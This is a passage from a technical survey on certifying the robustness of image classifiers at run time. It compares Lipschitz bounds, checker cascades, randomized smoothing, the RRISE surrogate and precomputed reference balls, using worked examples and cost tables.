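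In the example, "pedestrian" and "vehicle" each have a constant of √2. At ε = 0.5 in the L2 norm, the "vehicle" score could gain 2 × √2 × 0.5, or about 1.41, on the "pedestrian" score. This makes the score for abstaining 2.41, so the network answers "pedestrian", which has a score of 3. At ε = 0.8, the score for abstaining is 3.26 and the network abstains, although the true radius is 1. The version with one constant per pair adds only 2 × 0.8 to the "vehicle" score, so the score for abstaining is 2.6 and the network answers "pedestrian".

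The extra output changes what the network learns. No training picture is labelled "abstain", so the usual training procedure penalises the network for abstaining as well as for being wrong. The network can reduce the penalty by becoming less steep or by widening its margins. On CIFAR-10, the trained network had an upper bound of 15.8 on its constant, and tests showed the true constant was at least 11.0, so the bound was at most 44% too high.

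This approach lowers accuracy. At a tolerance of about 0.14 in L2, the globally robust network classified 77.0% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, against 85.7% for the conventional one. It classified 58.4% of the pictures correctly and certified them as robust. When Leino and colleagues attacked the network, it still classified 69.2% correctly, so the true share of correct and robust pictures lies between 58.4% and 69.2%. The check therefore rejected at most 10.8% of the test pictures even though they were correctly classified and robust. The same check certified none of the conventional network's answers.

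Leino and colleagues used a Lipschitz check to certify all 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, or 0.04 milliseconds per picture. A method that computes local Lipschitz constants took 5.8 seconds, and one based on linear relaxation took 2,516 seconds. The last works out to about a quarter of a second per picture, which is far too slow for a camera at 30 frames a second. They ran the pictures in batches on graphics cards, so a single frame would take longer than these averages, but the Lipschitz check should still fit easily into the 33 milliseconds between frames.

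Leino and colleagues proved that if local constants certify some finite set of inputs, another classifier can give those inputs the same labels and certify all of them with a single global constant. Their proof constructs a score that rises with the distance from the boundary between labels and is equally steep everywhere. Earlier researchers had doubted that a global constant could be tight enough, and the theorem removes this objection in principle. However, it doesn't show that training will find such a classifier, and the product of the layer norms may overestimate that classifier's constant.

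*Relaxing Local Robustness*, which extends the method, applies it to the aircraft collision-avoidance task on which many exact solvers have been tested. The property to be certified allows the advised turn to change, but only to the next setting to the left or right. *Relaxing Local Robustness* reports that its network certifies this in a single forward pass, while formal tools needed hours on smaller networks. However, the fast check requires engineers to train a new network, whereas the formal tools analyse an existing one.

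Brau and colleagues say that, of the known ways to obtain a deterministic guarantee, Lipschitz-bounded networks need the least computation. Most current designs give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. Some divide a layer's weights by their spectral norm, and others keep each weight matrix orthogonal (length-preserving) at every step of training. A penalty that encourages orthogonality only approximates it and doesn't strictly limit the constant. Engineers can usually compute the constrained weights once and store them, though one type of convolutional layer needs extra calculation on every input.

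Designers who bound a network's Lipschitz constant also use training objectives that widen its margins, because a network with a constant of 1 can still have margins close to zero. Its certificates are then valid, but the radii are too small to be useful. The Lipschitz-bounded network that Brau and colleagues compare with the standard one has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture. More training data also helps, but slowly. On CIFAR-10, each doubling adds about 5% to the share of pictures that are both certified and correctly classified.

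The largest gap is in transformers, the design behind most language models and many recent vision models. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so the output can change arbitrarily fast as the input grows. Researchers have proposed replacement layers with finite Lipschitz constants, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

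### A cascade of checkers

A fast check can leave a stable input undecided, and a complete verifier is usually too slow to run on every frame. *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness* (Mangal and Păsăreanu, 2022) proposes running three kinds of check in sequence. The over-approximate check covers every output the ball can produce and possibly others, as interval bounds do, so it can show that an input is stable but not that it is unstable. The under-approximate check examines only part of the ball, as an attack does. If it finds a point where the network gives a different answer, the monitor can reject the input at once, but a failed search does not prove that the input is stable. An exact solver decides the remaining inputs.

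The two-unit network shows how a cascade handles the same live input, (2, 1), at different L-infinity tolerances. This cascade tries intervals, then a zonotope, then an attack, and finally an exact solver.

| Tolerance | Check that decides | What it establishes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | intervals | "pedestrian" is at least 2.2, "vehicle" at most 1.8 | accept |
| 0.7 | zonotope | the margin is at least 0.4 | accept |
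| 0.9 | exact solver | the margin is at least 0.2 | accept |
| 1.2 | attack | (2, −0.2) scores 1.8 for "pedestrian" and 2.2 for "vehicle" | reject |

At a tolerance of 0.9, the zonotope bound on the margin is −0.2, and the attack finds no counterexample because none exists. The exact solver then checks the two sides of the second ReLU separately. If x₁ is at least x₂, the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the "vehicle" score is zero and the "pedestrian" score is above 2.2. The answer is "pedestrian" in both cases, so the monitor accepts.

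Here only one unit can switch sides, so the solver considers just two cases. In larger networks, the earlier bounds help the solver by identifying units that stay on one side throughout the ball. The solver of Katz and colleagues could serve as this last stage, since it can prove robustness for a given input and distance.

Sound accept checks and valid counterexamples cannot contradict each other, so the order of the fast checks affects only the running time. Trying the accept checks first makes sense if most live inputs are stable. An attack is worth running earlier if many inputs are expected to be unstable.

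Mangal and Păsăreanu include the exact stage to prevent unnecessary alarms, which they argue is an important requirement for autonomous systems, where switching to a fail-safe mode is highly undesirable. Given unlimited time, the cascade makes the same decisions as the exact monitor, with no false rejections or false acceptances. In their two case studies, the cascade rarely called the exact solver.

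Even rare calls to the solver can be too many for a live system. Liu and colleagues measured 11 seconds per complete check. At that speed, a monitor with 33 milliseconds per frame could send at most three inputs in a thousand to the solver, even if everything else took no time. A single call would also last about 330 frames, so the monitor could miss its deadline on some frames even if its average time per frame were low. The exact stage therefore needs a time limit.

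When the time limit expires, the monitor has to reject any input that is still undecided. These inputs have been neither proved robust nor successfully attacked, so many of them probably have a true radius close to ε, and accepting them would risk false acceptances. Rejecting them keeps the cascade sound but makes it incomplete, because some of them are stable and are falsely rejected. Mangal, in *Research Statement*, reports having shown that attackers can make runtime checks abstain needlessly. Against a cascade, they could do this by searching for inputs that keep the solver running until the limit expires.

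Maleki and Adibi test a cascade that contains only accept checks, ordered from fastest to slowest. On a digit classifier, the slow check, a semidefinite program, took 156 minutes on its own and certified 22% of the test images. Running a linear program first cut the total time to 72 minutes and raised the certified share to 36%. The share rose because the semidefinite solver often failed to finish on images that the linear program could certify. At most 48% of the images could have been robust, so the cascade may have missed a valid certificate for up to 12%. An exact stage would settle those cases, but even without one the cascade is far too slow for a camera.

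All the checks in such a cascade examine the same network. A cascading ensemble instead passes the input through several networks in turn and returns the first certified answer. Mangal found that this is unsound. The first network may fail to certify its answer at one input, so the ensemble returns the second network's certified answer, but at a nearby input the first network may certify a different answer. Each certificate is valid for its own network, but the ensemble's answer still changes within ε.

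### Cost, tightness and supported networks

The methods differ in live cost, in how close they come to the true radius and in the networks they can handle.

| Method | Live cost | Tightness | Networks | Usual norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | about two forward passes | loose unless training targets interval bounds | most feed-forward networks | L-infinity |
| Zonotopes and linear bounds | many times a forward pass on large networks | better, but loose when many ReLUs can switch | most feed-forward networks | mainly L-infinity |
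| Linear and semidefinite programs | often seconds or minutes | usually the tightest of the incomplete checks | small or moderate networks | mainly L-infinity |
| Global Lipschitz constants | one forward pass and a few subtractions | useful only after suitable training | dense and convolutional networks, but not standard attention | L2 |
| Cascade with an exact stage | low for most inputs, very high for a few | exact if the solver finishes | those the exact solver can handle | the norm that all its checks share |

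The Lipschitz check is the obvious candidate for an engineer who can choose how to train the network and whose disturbances are limited in L2. It is the only method in the table that adds almost no computation at run time and still certified more than half of the test pictures on a task like CIFAR-10. The case for it is weaker when disturbances are limited in L-infinity. Leino and colleagues found that the product of layer norms gives a loose bound there, and converting an L2 certificate to L-infinity divides the radius by a factor that grows with the number of pixels. In the two-pixel example, an L2 radius of 1 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only about 0.71, less than the 0.83 from the zonotope.

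If nobody can retrain the network, bound propagation is the practical starting point. Brau and colleagues judge that verifiers based on relaxations are not yet fast enough even for systems with soft deadlines, which can tolerate an occasional late result. That judgment fits the quarter of a second per picture that Leino and colleagues measured for linear relaxation, but it seems too harsh for plain intervals, which are faster but fail to certify many stable inputs. A cascade makes sense where the network is small and a false rejection would cause serious problems.

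### Sharing work between inputs

Verifiers normally check each input separately, although many inputs resemble each other. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built BaVerLy, a verifier that checks small groups of inputs together. It remains sound and complete, and works with the L-infinity norm.

BaVerLy first runs all the inputs through the network and records which ReLU units are active for each. It groups inputs that have the same label and similar activity patterns, because combining them should add few units that could be either active or inactive. It computes bounds for each input in a group separately up to an intermediate layer, then analyses the remaining layers for the whole group together. Joining the inputs at the first layer would work badly because even the two most similar MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in L-infinity distance, which is usually much more than ε. Deeper layers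 tend to represent images of the same class more similarly.

If the joint analysis finds no counterexample, every input in the group is robust. If it finds a possible counterexample, a marker identifies the input it belongs to. BaVerLy then checks that input on its own, starting from the first layer and reusing the bounds it already has, and continues with the others. It also adjusts the group size as it runs, favouring sizes at which it has verified the most inputs per second.

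On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the inputs one by one, and 4.1 times as fast in the best case, where the total time fell from 24 hours to 6. The speedup helps engineers who verify a test set or prepare reference balls before deployment. It does little for a live stream, because BaVerLy needs the whole set of inputs before it can form its groups. A monitor could collect consecutive frames, which are often similar, but waiting for 30 frames would delay the first answer by about a second. Even a fourfold speedup would only shorten an 11-second check to about 3 seconds.

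Shared certificates, which Fischer and colleagues proposed in 2022, suit a stream of inputs better. As Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen describe them, engineers verify several thousand training inputs in advance and combine the shapes that arise in an intermediate layer into larger templates. An exact verifier then confirms that every value inside a template leads to the same label. At runtime, the monitor propagates bounds for the live input only as far as that layer. If the resulting shape lies inside a template, the monitor can accept the input without analysing the later layers.

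Building the templates takes hours, but it happens before deployment. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen object that the method works only with incomplete verification and so may obscure how robust a network is. This limitation matters when engineers compare two networks, but much less for a pessimistic monitor, which already relies on incomplete checks. The speedup depends on how closely the live inputs resemble the training inputs. When a shape fits no template, the monitor must continue the analysis through the remaining layers, and comparing the shape with the templates has only added computation.

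## Can sampling or a learned estimator supply the radius?

The methods in the previous section all use the network's weights, and the fastest, the Lipschitz check, does not yet work well for transformers. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs for noisy copies of the input, so it works with a network of any size or design. It calculates a radius from how often those outputs agree, which takes hundreds or thousands of runs per input. A newer approach trains a second network to predict the outcome of those runs, which is far faster but gives a weaker guarantee.

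### How agreement under noise gives a radius

Let f be the original network. The program changes every pixel by an independent random amount that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f gives to the largest share of all possible noisy copies. Call that share p. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p is above one half, g gives the same answer everywhere within an L2 distance of

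R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about 2 for 0.977.

The linear classifier from earlier, which outputs "pedestrian" when 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is above zero, shows where the formula comes from. The input (3, 1) lies 1.6 from the boundary, so noise changes the output only if it moves the input more than 1.6 towards the boundary. With σ = 1, movement in that direction follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so 94.5% of noisy copies are still classified as "pedestrian". The formula reverses this step and recovers the exact radius, Φ⁻¹(0.945) = 1.6.

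Deep networks have curved boundaries, but Cohen and colleagues showed that a straight boundary is the worst case. Among all classifiers that give a label to a share p of the noisy copies of x, the one that gives that label least often after a disturbance of length d is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to the disturbance. It gives the label to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the noisy copies of the disturbed input, where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This share stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier gives the label at least as often, so g's output does not change within that distance.

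No larger radius follows from p alone, but *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives one by also using the classifier's Lipschitz continuity. The formula groups all other labels together, which discards useful information when there are many. If 40% of the copies get the winning label and no other label gets more than 10%, the formula gives no radius, because 40% is below one half. A longer version that uses both shares, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.4) − Φ⁻¹(0.1)), gives about 0.51σ.

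### The certificate covers the smoothed classifier

The radius applies to g, not to f. The two give the same answers for a linear classifier, but a deep network may label the live picture "vehicle" and 95% of its noisy copies "pedestrian". The certificate then supports "pedestrian", so a system that uses smoothing has to output the most frequent label among the noisy copies. If it used the label from one ordinary run of f, the monitor would be certifying a different classifier from the one that controls the brakes.

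Smoothing the classifier reduces its accuracy. More noise raises the radius for a given level of agreement but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius. For a radius of 0.5, they used σ = 0.25. The smoothed classifier was right on 67% of the pictures, and both right and certified at that radius on 49%. For a radius of 3, they used σ = 1, and the two figures fell to 44% and 12%.

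The network must also cope with noisy pictures, so engineers normally add noise during training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without this step. The theorem holds for any network, but the radius it gives for an off-the-shelf one is often too small to use.

### From counted answers to a lower bound

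Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first run 100 noisy copies of the input through the network to choose the label. They then draw a fresh set of n copies and count the number k that receive that label. Reusing the first set could overestimate p, because the label may have won there partly by luck.

The share k/n can be higher than p, so using it directly could overestimate the radius. The usual remedy is the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, the value of p at which k or more agreeing answers out of n would occur with probability α. For any smaller p, that probability would be below α. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to the fingerprints that programs use to recognise known images, writes the bound as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which software can evaluate directly.

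The linear example shows how the bound depends on the number of copies. Here σ is 1, α is 0.001, and the counts are as close as possible to the true share of 94.5%.

| Noisy copies | Copies that agree | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.845 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 945 | 0.919 | 1.40 |
| 10,000 | 9,452 | 0.938 | 1.54 |
| 100,000 | 94,520 | 0.943 | 1.58 |

The true radius is 1.6 in every row. At a tolerance of 1.2, a monitor that draws 100 copies falsely rejects this input, and one that draws 1,000 accepts it. At a tolerance of 1.5, the monitor needs about 10,000 copies to accept the input.

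Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), so the certified radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α = 0.001, increasing n from 100 to 100,000 raises this limit only from 1.50σ to 3.81σ, a factor of about 2.5.

### Cutting the number of runs

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture on a single graphics card. At the ImageNet speed, a monitor with 33 milliseconds per frame can process about 30 copies, which limits the radius it can certify to 0.82σ.

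Simply drawing fewer copies works better than these figures suggest, because the last 90% of the copies add little. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly reduce the radius by about 20%. They approximate the expected radius after n copies as

σ Φ⁻¹(p − z√(p(1 − p)/n))

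where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. For 1,000 copies in the linear example, this gives 1.43, slightly more than the 1.40 in the table. The approximation can therefore err on the unsafe side, and a monitor should use it only to plan its sampling. After 1,000 copies with 945 agreeing, for instance, it predicts that even unlimited sampling would give a radius of about 1.6. If the tolerance is 2, the monitor can stop and reject. A wrong prediction at this point could cost a false rejection but never a false acceptance.

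Stopping early to accept needs more care, because an ordinary confidence bound is valid only for one calculation after a number of copies fixed in advance. A program that recalculates the bound after every batch and stops at the first favourable result has many chances to accept wrongly, so its error rate can exceed α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) replaces the single bound with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold together with probability 1 − α. One version doubles the number of copies between checks and divides α among the checks, giving half to the first, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third, and so on.

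In another version, an imaginary gambler bets on the next answer at odds that would be fair if p had some candidate value. If the candidate is correct, the probability that the gambler's money ever grows by a factor of 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.001, the program can therefore rule out a candidate once the money has grown a thousandfold. It doesn't have to play a separate game for every candidate, because the values not yet ruled out always form an interval, and a binary search finds its ends.

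Confidence sequences suit a monitor because it only has to decide whether the radius reaches ε, which is equivalent to deciding whether p is at least Φ(ε/σ). For ε = 1.2 and σ = 1, this threshold is 0.885. The monitor accepts when the lower limit on p passes the threshold and rejects when the upper limit falls below it. On CIFAR-10, Voráček's betting method needed an average of 531 copies to decide a radius of 0.5, and about 2,100 to 2,200 for radii of 1.25 and 2. An earlier adaptive method needed between 1,976 and 4,623. The betting method still took 0.05 to 0.17 seconds per picture, which is too slow for 30 frames a second. Inputs with p close to the threshold take the longest to decide, so they are the most likely to miss the deadline.

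Setting a sampling budget for each input saves work similarly. Chen and colleagues' 2022 method roughly estimates p from a small first sample, then uses that estimate to decide how many more copies of the input to sample. Voráček points out that the method's limit on the lost radius is only heuristic, whereas a confidence sequence allows sampling to stop at a chosen precision with a guarantee.

Other methods avoid running the network on noisy copies of the input. *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh, 2021) tracks the mean and spread of the noise through the network layer by layer, mainly to speed up training. It assumes the values inside the network follow a normal distribution. Lin and colleagues run the network once, approximate it near the input with a linear function, and sample from a simple distribution in place of the network's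 noisy answers. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, this was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing.

Lin and colleagues also apply a Clopper–Pearson bound and argue that their certificate is valid, but their bound limits only the sampling error in the approximate distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real answers. If the linear function misses a sharp bend nearby, drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

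### RRISE: predicting the share in one pass

Ordinary smoothing estimates p from scratch for every input. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict from the clean picture alone what share of its noisy copies would get each label. This prediction is fast but will have errors, which *RRISE* measures before deployment.

To prepare the training data, a program runs the original network on up to 10,000 noisy copies of every training picture and records the share that receives each label. The surrogate starts as a copy of the original network, and in the main experiments only its final layer changes during training. Training minimises cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between predicted and recorded shares. Cross-entropy is linear in the recorded shares, so random errors in them cancel on average when the program calculates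 weight updates. An earlier surrogate by Bhardwaj and colleagues used a nonlinear measure, for which these errors don't cancel.

For a new input, the surrogate predicts a label and a share q for it. If q is too high, the radius will be too large. Park and colleagues therefore subtract a fixed offset δ, which they find by conformal calibration, a method that turns past prediction errors into a limit on future ones. It uses M inputs that had no part in the surrogate's training:

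1. Run the surrogate on each calibration input and record its label and its predicted share q.
2. Run the original network on many noisy copies of the input, count how often it gives the surrogate's label, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson lower bound that fails with probability at most β.
3. Subtract this bound from q to get the overprediction for that input.
4. Sort the M overpredictions from smallest to largest and take the one at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up. This is δ, or zero if the value is negative.

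With 999 calibration inputs and γ = 0.01, δ is the 990th smallest overprediction. The live monitor calculates the radius as σΦ⁻¹(q − δ). If σ is 0.25, q is 0.97 and δ is 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.92), or about 0.35. Without subtracting δ, it would be about 0.47.

Proposition 1 of the paper guarantees that, for a new input drawn from the same distribution as the calibration inputs,

P(p ≥ q − δ) ≥ 1 − β − γ

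The proof uses a hypothetical step in which the program also samples noisy copies of the new input. The overprediction for that input would then be one more draw from the same source as the other M, equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would exceed δ with probability at most γ. The Clopper–Pearson bound computed from the hypothetical samples would be too high with probability at most β. If neither error occurs, q − δ is at most the true share of the surrogate's label, which cannot exceed p, the share of the most frequent label.

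If q − δ is above one half, the radius is positive. If neither error has occurred either, the original network gives the surrogate's label to more than half of the noisy copies, so that label is also the smoothed classifier's answer. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer throughout the ball. This does not certify the surrogate's own answers at other points in the ball.

### Accuracy, cost and the failure level

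Park and colleagues tested RRISE on four datasets of small images, each with a different type of network. They compared it with fixed sampling of 10,000 copies, a per-input budget based on Seferis and colleagues, an early-stopping rule inspired by Voráček, and the surrogate of Bhardwaj and colleagues, to which they added the same calibration. The table gives the reported certified accuracy, defined as the share of test images that a method classifies correctly with a positive radius.

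| Dataset | Network | Fixed sampling | RRISE | Earlier surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (10 types of clothing) | MLP-Mixer | 87.63% | 87.44% | 87.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 70.88% | 70.26% | 72.79% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | EfficientNet-B0 | 34.75% | 33.91% | 17.76% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | Vision transformer | 27.98% | 27.43% | 22.37% |

RRISE is within 0.84 percentage points of fixed sampling on every dataset. However, this comparison allows a failure probability of 25% (for RRISE, β = 0.001 and γ = 0.249), so the bound may be invalid for a quarter of all inputs. A safety monitor would need a far lower failure probability, and the paper's appendix gives results down to 1%.

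| Dataset | δ at 25% | δ at 1% | Largest possible radius at 1% | Correct with a positive radius at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.15 | about 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.06 | about 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.76 | none | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.66 | none | 0% |

The last two columns are calculated from the reported offsets and the reported number and accuracy of the pictures just above the certification threshold. The surrogate's predicted share can't exceed 1, so with an offset of 0.76 the bound is never above 0.24 and no picture gets a positive radius. Yet the appendix lists the same certified accuracy at every failure level, including 33.91% for CIFAR-100 at 1%, which contradicts the paper's own definition. The reported figures seem to leave out the offset, so the 0.84-point gap is poor evidence of how many inputs a calibrated monitor would accept.

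Tightening the failure level reduces the radius much less with sampling than with RRISE. If all 10,000 copies agree, going from 25% to 1% lowers the certified radius only from 3.63σ to 3.31σ. With sampling, drawing more copies of an input can reduce the uncertainty about that input. RRISE subtracts the same offset from every prediction, and the least predictable inputs determine how large that offset is.

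RRISE saves computation, but only after a large amount of initial sampling. Sampling 10,000 copies of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures takes 500 million runs, as many as fixed sampling would use on 50,000 live inputs. RRISE's total computation matches that of fixed sampling after about 50,000 to 60,000 inputs on three datasets and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet. A camera would deliver that many frames within an hour.

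Park and colleagues put RRISE's break-even point against the two adaptive sampling methods at about 211,000 and 181,000 inputs on CIFAR-10. Those figures match looser settings of the two methods, which use about 2,400 and 2,800 runs per input. With the 5,883 and 7,281 runs they report for their main comparison, RRISE would break even after only about 85,000 and 69,000 inputs. For a live monitor, it matters more that each RRISE check takes one run and can meet a deadline that sampling would miss.

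Park and colleagues name the initial overhead as the main limitation. They also note that a change in the input distribution may require recalibration, that each surrogate works for only one noise level, and that they tested only image classification.

### Which inputs the guarantee covers

The probability in Proposition 1 is an average over inputs drawn like the calibration data, not a 99% guarantee for each input. If 2% of a car's pictures show cyclists at night, the bound could be invalid for half of those pictures and valid for all others, and the overall failure rate would still be 1%.

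The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, so the failure rate with any one set may be higher or lower. Park and colleagues calibrate on 10% of the test pictures, which is 1,000 for a test set of 10,000. With γ = 1% and 1,000 calibration inputs, the offset's real failure rate typically varies by about 0.3 percentage points either way.

A larger problem is that the guarantee limits the failure rate over all inputs, but the system acts only on the inputs that the monitor accepts. If 10,000 inputs arrive and the failure budget is 1%, about 100 may have an invalid bound, and all 100 could be among the accepted inputs.

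| Inputs accepted out of 10,000 | Largest possible share of acceptances with an invalid bound |
|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 500 | 20% |
| 100 | 100% |

In general, the ceiling is (β + γ) divided by the share of inputs that the monitor accepts. The actual figure may be much lower, and not every invalid bound causes a false acceptance. But there is reason to expect failures to be more common among the acceptances, because the monitor accepts the inputs with the highest predictions, and a prediction may be high because the surrogate has overestimated the share. The corollary's wording, that the answers match with probability at least 1 − β − γ "if" the radius is positive, is easy to misread. Its proof limits how often a positive radius and a failure occur together, not the failure rate among positive radii.

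Ordinary smoothing doesn't escape this problem entirely. If every input in a stream has a true radius below ε, every acceptance is false, however small α is. But smoothing's error rate stays at or below α for each individual input, even one from an unfamiliar distribution or one chosen by an attacker, provided the attacker cannot predict the noise. An attacker can still force rejections. Cohen and colleagues describe a disturbance that leaves the two leading labels almost tied, so that the program abstains.

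An attack undermines RRISE's guarantee itself, because Proposition 1 assumes that the live picture comes from the same distribution as the calibration pictures, and a deliberately altered picture does not. The surrogate is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker can look for a small change that raises its predicted share while the true share stays low. Calibration on undisturbed pictures does not limit how much such a change can raise the prediction. Snow, a failing sensor or a new type of road can break the same assumption without an attacker.

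RRISE is therefore pessimistic, in the sense used so far, only on average over familiar inputs. An engineer could still use it ahead of a sampling check. The surrogate would reject inputs that seem very unlikely to pass, and the monitor would sample only the rest. An error by the surrogate could then cause only a false rejection, because the monitor would accept an input only after testing noisy copies of it. The sampling would have to finish before the deadline, which limits this approach to small networks, small radii or systems that can wait a fraction of a second.

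## Can a live input be checked against balls verified in advance?

Bound propagation and sampling both analyse the live input while the system waits for an answer. A form B monitor only measures the distance from the live input to labelled reference pictures. Engineers verify a ball around each picture before deployment, so they can use even a complete verifier that takes 11 seconds per call.

The monitor accepts a live input x if it lies within the certified radius rᵢ of at least one reference point cᵢ, meaning ‖x − cᵢ‖ ≤ rᵢ. If engineers keep only reference points that the network classifies correctly, the network gives x the label that a person gave to cᵢ. That label is correct for x as long as the true label doesn't change inside the ball, which is a reasonable assumption for small balls. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that CIFAR-10 training pictures from different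 classes differ by at least 0.212 in L-infinity, about seven times the disturbance of 0.031 that researchers commonly test.

### From a ball to a certified radius

Lying inside a ball is not enough to meet a tolerance, because x may be close to the edge. But every point within rᵢ − ‖x − cᵢ‖ of x is also within rᵢ of cᵢ, by the triangle inequality, and so receives the same answer. The stored balls therefore give a certified radius for x:

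r̂(x) = maxᵢ (rᵢ − ‖x − cᵢ‖)

A monitor that accepts x when r̂(x) ≥ ε is pessimistic. It gives the full guarantee of form A and a link to a human label.

The linear classifier from earlier answers "pedestrian" when 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is above zero and "vehicle" when it is below. In this example, the tolerance is 0.3 and there are three reference points: A = (3, 1), a pedestrian with radius 1.6; B = (1, 1), a pedestrian with radius 0.4; and C = (0, 0), a vehicle with radius 1.

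| Live input | Ball that contains it | Distance from centre | Certified radius | True radius | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 1) | A | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.88 | accepts: correct |
| (0.6, 0) | C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | accepts: correct |
| (0.8, 0.7) | B | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | rejects: correct |
| (1, 3) | none | – | none | 2.0 | rejects: false rejection |

A monitor that only checked whether the input was inside a ball would have accepted (0.8, 0.7), even though the network's answer changes if that input moves by 0.04. The last row shows the typical failure of form B. The monitor rejects (1, 3), the most stable of the four inputs, only because no reference point is near it.

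### Errors in the search

The monitor has to search thousands of balls for one that contains the input. It should check every centre within the largest stored radius of the input, not just the nearest one. For example, (1.8, 1) is closer to B than to A, but only A's ball contains it, so a monitor that checked only the nearest centre would falsely reject it.

For very large reference sets, engineers may use an approximate search, which is faster but sometimes misses a neighbour. If it misses the only ball that covers x, the monitor rejects x, which is a false rejection if x is stable. A miss cannot cause a false acceptance, provided the monitor computes the true distance to any point the search returns and compares it with that point's own radius.

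Compression can break this condition. Suppose the monitor saves memory by storing only x₁ for each reference point. The live input (1.05, 0.5) then appears to be 0.05 from B, which leaves a certified radius of 0.35, so the monitor accepts it. The real distance is 0.50, so the input is outside B's ball, and its true radius is 0.03. Comparing the network's answer with B's label wouldn't reveal the mistake, since both are "pedestrian".

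The monitor can still safely discard candidate centres using a representation that shrinks distances, because if the shrunken distance exceeds the radius, so does the true one. It can then compute the true distance to the rest. If the stored centres are rounded, and each lies within q of the original, the monitor can add q to every distance so that its errors are again false rejections.

### Coverage

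Form B is useful only if most live inputs land well inside some ball, and for images they mostly don't. Even the two most similar MNIST test images are 0.33 apart in L-infinity, so a ball around one digit would need at least that radius to contain another. But two references with different labels can't both have balls of radius 0.5, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and both balls would contain the uniform grey image. If fresh digits differ from the references as much as the test digits differ from each other, a monitor with balls of radius 0.1 would reject every fresh digit.

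Adding reference points increases coverage only slowly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model the clean pictures as a surface of low dimension k in the space of all d pixel values. A disturbance can push a picture off this surface in any of the remaining d − k directions. They prove an upper limit on how much of the region within ε of the surface can be covered by balls of radius ε around sample points. For a fixed number of samples, this limit falls to zero as d − k grows.

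If the clean pictures lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet, and the reference points form a square grid just close enough for their balls to cover the sheet, the balls fill at most π/d of the neighbourhood. With 784 pixels, that is 0.4%. For a ten-dimensional surface, with ε as the unit of length, such a grid needs about 98 balls per unit of volume to cover the surface, while covering the neighbourhood takes at least 29 billion.

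These figures assume that the balls are no larger than the disturbance, which is the worst case for a monitor. Suppose a disturbance moves a clean picture straight off the sheet by 0.6, and the nearest reference point is 0.8 from the clean picture. By Pythagoras, the disturbed picture is 1 from the reference, so a ball of radius 0.6 misses it and a ball of radius 1 contains it. To certify that the disturbed picture tolerates a further 0.6, the ball needs a radius of 1.6. Enlarging the balls therefore helps more than adding more of them, though even covering the sheet takes a number of references that grows exponentially with k.

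Engineers can get larger regions by verifying a single region around a group of similar inputs, as in *DeepSafe*. But *DeepSafe* cautions that the edges of a group may lie where data are sparse and labels differ.

Balls may also be the wrong shape. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point can need exponentially fewer samples than one that is reliable only inside balls. The set of inputs that share a nearest training point, called a Voronoi cell, extends away from the surface the data lie on, in the directions that balls cover badly. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) trains networks on these cells and reports strong results on MNIST. This training does not prove anything about the cells, so a monitor would still need a verifier for them.

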